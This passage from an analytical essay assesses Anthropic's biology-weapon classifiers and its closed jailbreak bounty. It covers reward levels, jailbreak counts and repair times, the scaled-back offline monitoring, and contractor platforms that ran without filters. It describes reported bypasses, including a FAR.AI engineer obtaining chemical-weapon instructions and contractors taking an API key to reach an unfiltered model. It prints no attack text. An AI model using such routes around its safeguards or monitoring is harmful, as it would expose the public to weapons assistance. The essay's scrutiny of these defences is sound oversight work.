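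Anthropic replied in the same document that nobody can calculate the risk of an AI-assisted attack from solid real-world statistics, so a precise target would have had little basis. It also pointed out that the RSP has criteria for monitoring and repair, which would make no sense if the filters had to be perfect. Finally, it compared the safeguards with what came before, when almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. The comparison is fair, and the February and May results support it, since the finders were skilled people who had to work for their prizes. But safeguards can be much better than before and still not be good enough for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

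Perrigo noted that Anthropic, not a regulator, judges whether it is following the RSP, and that breaking the policy carries no outside penalty except perhaps to its reputation. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day of the release, added that the company can also change the rules. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and the article argued that it had not fully done so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and denied that the company could change its commitments at any time. Changes need the approval of the board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. Anthropic later added that the current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4, but Obsolete replied that the detailed warning-sign tests promised in 2023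 were still missing.

Besides running the bounty, Anthropic worked with government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute to test the filters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company showed them the classifiers' scores directly so that they could refine their attacks. This only partly answers the complaint that Anthropic marked its own work, because testers can find holes without having any say over whether the product goes on sale. The public safeguards report was also redacted, leaving out details of the threat models and the arrangements for partners' systems.

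In August 2025, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* credited OpenAI and especially Anthropic with "decent evidence that their safeguards are pretty robust", but not with a full safety case, meaning a complete argument that a system is safe enough to use. This seems a fair assessment of the evidence Anthropic published in May.

The most eye-catching objection came from the research organisation FAR.AI. According to *FAR.AI 2025 Q2* (2025), a FAR.AI engineer bypassed the ASL-3 protections on the day Claude Opus 4 came out and obtained detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon. The new filters tested in the bounty covered only biological weapons at that point, so this was not a failure of those filters. Anthropic was partly responsible for the confusion because it had described the protections in terms of CBRN weapons and put the restriction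 to biology in a footnote. The organisation said it had since made the method work in other, unnamed domains and was discussing fixes with Anthropic. Anthropic had said at release that it expected people to find new jailbreaks and that it would have to keep improving the filters in response.

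## What the continuing bounty has shown since the release

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), published nine months after the release, gives the fullest public account of the continuing bounty. Under the rewritten RSP, Anthropic plans to publish such a report every three to six months, covering all its models and their protections.

### Terms and rewards

Researchers who join the continuing bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement and open an account with an email address from HackerOne. Anthropic gives them free access to a model and monitors their attempts, which it can use for training. The researchers try to get informative answers to eight harmful questions about biology, and an automated grader determines whether they have succeeded. The continuing bounty therefore tests only the protection against biological weapons, whatever the May round covered. Anthropic considers chemical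 weapons less likely to cause harm on the same scale, partly because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks and could be caught between them.

Training the filters on the testers' attempts helps Anthropic fix weaknesses, but it also makes the bounty's results harder to interpret. Filters trained on thousands of attacks on the same eight questions may block attacks on those questions better than attacks on the rest of the subject. If so, a month without a jailbreak is weaker evidence of the filters' overall strength than it seems, unless Anthropic changes the questions periodically.

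Since May 2025 the programme has averaged more than 100 active researchers a month. Anthropic had not published a similar figure for the May round, although its argument about private jailbreaks relied on having many testers. Anthropic did not define "active", so the monthly average isn't directly comparable with the 183 active testers of 2024.

The top reward has risen a good deal, though the current figure is unclear. *Risk Report*, published in February, gives $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives $35,000. The post is undated, but its author mentions that Anthropic had delayed the public release of Claude Mythos, so it is almost certainly later than *Risk Report*. Either Anthropic has lowered the maximum or the author relied on an old web page.

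| Date | Top reward | Programme |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $15,000 | Invite-only test of the prototype filters |
| 14 May 2025 | $25,000 | The May 2025 round |
| Late May 2025 | $26,000 | The May round or the continuing bounty |
| February 2026 | $45,000 | The continuing bounty |
| Probably spring 2026 or later | $35,000 | The continuing bounty, according to the forum post |

In May 2025 Anthropic said it might pay more if jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere or if too few people took part. It has not said whether either reason applied. A shortage of testers seems unlikely, since 100 are active each month. Stronger filters could also explain the higher reward, since a fixed reward pays less per hour if jailbreaks take longer to find. A winner who spent 90 hours on a jailbreak would earn $500 an hour at $45,000, the same rate as for 50 hours' work at the May maximum.

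### Results against the plans of May 2025

By February 2026, Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak against the new filters. Its forecast had allowed for one to be available on up to 10 to 20% of days, so the filters did better than expected on this measure. Anthropic also pays companies to search the deep and dark web for jailbreaks, and they had found no universal ones in private spaces. Anthropic acknowledged that the companies might simply have failed to get into the places where people trade them.

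Bounty participants and other outside testers found jailbreaks. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, and was working on those. It did not say how many jailbreaks there were, how many came from the bounty or how long the fixes took, only that the jailbreaks "took longer to remediate than we had hoped".

The forecast allowed for at most about 73 exposed days a year, and slow repairs use them up. If each repair takes 30 days, two public jailbreaks in a year would mean 60 exposed days, which is within the limit, but three would mean 90, which is over it. The forecast has held so far because public jailbreaks have been rare, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it would still hold if they became common.

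Anthropic might well repair a public jailbreak faster than a private one, because it considers how widely known a method is when deciding how to respond. It also considers how good the answers are, what a fix would cost and how much it would inconvenience ordinary users. The repair times for private jailbreaks may therefore overstate how long a public one would take to repair. However, Anthropic found that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses. It presented this as good news because one repair may stop several attacks, but one slow repair may also leave several attacks working.

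Anthropic promised to discuss repair times again in its next Risk Report, which it published on 14 August 2026. The blogger thezvi (2026) reviewed it section by section in *Anthropic Risk Report* but gives no repair times. He found that the report's discussion of the classifiers mostly repeated earlier reports. It is still unclear whether repairs have become faster.

In its October 2024 outline of the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic named the bounty and offline monitoring as two ways to detect a new jailbreak. In May 2025 it planned to test the monitoring on traffic from the bounty. By February it had "de-emphasized" the monitoring because the results were not "actionable enough to prioritize". It did not publish a catch rate for the monitoring.

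With less monitoring, Anthropic has to rely more on people reporting jailbreaks, and an attacker who quietly uses one is more likely to go unnoticed. Anthropic has since moved partway back towards more monitoring. It lists offline monitoring among the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. By August it was also moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, according to a security blog's reading of the second Risk Report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The aim is to catch misuse that looks harmless in any single request and becomes apparent only across many.

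The bounty may not be Anthropic's best way of finding jailbreaks either. In the August section on classifiers, thezvi was most struck that the UK AI Security Institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. Its testers had help that bounty hunters may not get, including a direct view of the classifiers' scores. Anthropic also aims to make its internal red-teaming better at finding jailbreaks than all the bounty participants combined, but it had not done so by August.

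### Tests of newer filters

Anthropic has changed the filters repeatedly since May 2025 to make them stronger and cheaper. It generally runs a separate bounty on the new version before a significant change. The results since the release therefore come from different versions of the filters.

The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that by January 2026 testers had spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, although they did find narrower ones. They were probably testing the successor filters that Cunningham and colleagues developed. CNAS calls this result a first for Anthropic, but testers also found no universal jailbreak in 2024, against a filter that was too strict to sell.

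The newer result is still weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. On the filters that guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, testers found four jailbreaks that answered all eight questions in 695,000 queries. If an attempt means the same as a query, the same rate would produce an average of 1.14 such jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts. The chance of finding none would be

$$P(0) = e^{-1.14} \approx 0.32$$

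so filters that were no better than the old ones would pass this test about one time in three. The calculation assumes that jailbreaks turn up independently and at a steady rate, which is only roughly true of people who learn as they go.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute developed a more powerful attack method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, according to CNAS. Filters that worked against one year's attack methods may not work against those developed the next year.

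Testers also found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours during the bounty before the release of Claude Fable 5. The February 2025 challenge had produced one universal jailbreak and one borderline case in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, testers would most likely find none in 1,000 hours even if the filters had not improved, so this result is reassuring mainly in combination with the others.

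After redeploying Fable 5 worldwide, Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme, this time for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. The announcement names no reward. Anthropic published a draft severity scale with it, running from 0 to 4, which scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of task it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
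- how easily somebody could find it

Universality is only one of the four factors in the rating, and Anthropic can rate a narrow or unreliable jailbreak higher if a single output is dangerous enough, such as a serious unknown flaw in widely used software. The biology bounty pays less for a jailbreak that answers one question than for one that answers all eight. The two approaches make sense if a biological weapon takes months of help to build, while one software flaw can be enough for an attack.

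### The contractors who had no filters

From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological blocking filters were off for all traffic on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers to help train it. This is the most serious failure of the filters that Anthropic has disclosed, and it did not involve a jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) cites the August Risk Report's figures of roughly 50,000 people and about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside companies had vetted them, often with checks that Anthropic judged too weak to stop even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about.

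The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged. Nothing reached a reviewer, so Anthropic could find suspicious conversations only by going back through the transcripts. Anthropic thought a would-be attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026, for example as a red-teamer.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same platforms, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to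 have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. That is plausible given Anthropic's view that an attacker needs help for weeks, but the conclusion depends on Sonnet 5 having spotted the dangerous conversations among 133 million exchanges.

The continuing bounty ran throughout these eleven months but could not have found the problem, because its participants attack a model that Anthropic has set up for them with the filters on. They can test how strong the filters are, but they can't check whether Anthropic has switched them on everywhere else. The contractors could have noticed, but someone who doesn't know the rules can't tell an answer that should have been blocked from any other answer.

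Anthropic had a test that could have caught the problem. According to the February report, it regularly sent identical prompts through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds to check that the filters blocked the same things on each. Anthropic left the contractor platforms out of its February risk assessment because it did not think of them as a place where misuse could happen. In August it raised its assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low" and said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere.

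The gap also affects how to read the forecast. In a footnote to the February report, Anthropic wrote that it would treat any period when its output filters were down and harmful queries got answers as somewhat worse than a period with a universal jailbreak available. It expected such periods to be rare, but one had already lasted nine months when it wrote this. The comparison isn't exact, because the forecast was about jailbreaks that anyone could find online, while the gap was open only to people with access to the platforms. Still, the gap left 50,000 people with no filter, which is a larger exposure than anything the bounty has turned up.

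In a second incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that gives direct access to models. For about two weeks, their access included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking filters for biology. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. thezvi remarked that there is a good chance that someone who claims to have got past the classifiers went around them without using a jailbreak.

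Some people also have permission to use Claude without the filters. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. These figures exclude a separate service for US government staff with security clearance. The bounty can't show whether any of these users misuse the models. Anthropic depends on vetting, continued checks on these customers and searches for leaked keys for that.

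### Criticism of closed bounties

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises the bounties run by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as too narrow. Its author wants easier entry for people without a record in the field, public submissions wherever possible, and examples of reports that the companies accepted and rejected. The author also thinks developers should pay for jailbreaks that work only occasionally, because a terrorist group with a capable model might need only one success.

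Anthropic has kept the bounty closed mainly because it can give a small group timely feedback. That reason was more convincing when people had to check the reports. Grading is now automatic, and the forum post suggests using language models to screen public submissions too. A better reason for vetting participants is that a grader's feedback helps anyone refine an attack, including someone who plans to use it. As a compromise, the author proposes a test environment where newcomers sign a non-disclosure agreement and show what they can do. People without an invitation can already use the public reporting form, which included a biological question to test against and promised successful reporters a reply within seven days, but no money.

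The argument over narrow scope is about how much help an attacker needs. thezvi thinks one conversation could matter a great deal to an attacker with only one or two obstacles left, so a jailbreak that answers a single question could be dangerous. Anthropic still expects, though not confidently, that people with months to spend on a weapon would gain much more from continued help. The bounty also pays for partial successes, so it can reveal some of the narrower weaknesses too.

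Keeping all of the results secret is harder to justify. Publishing a working jailbreak or the test questions could help attackers, but publishing the number of universal jailbreaks found each year, the typical repair time or the total paid out would not carry that risk. Anthropic published comparable figures, except repair times, for the 2024 programme and the February 2025 challenge without apparent harm. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, so they may not be able to supply the missing figures themselves.

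OpenAI's arrangements are similar. The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March excludes jailbreaks, which it leaves to occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk. According to the forum post, one of these campaigns offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer five biology questions, and participants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.
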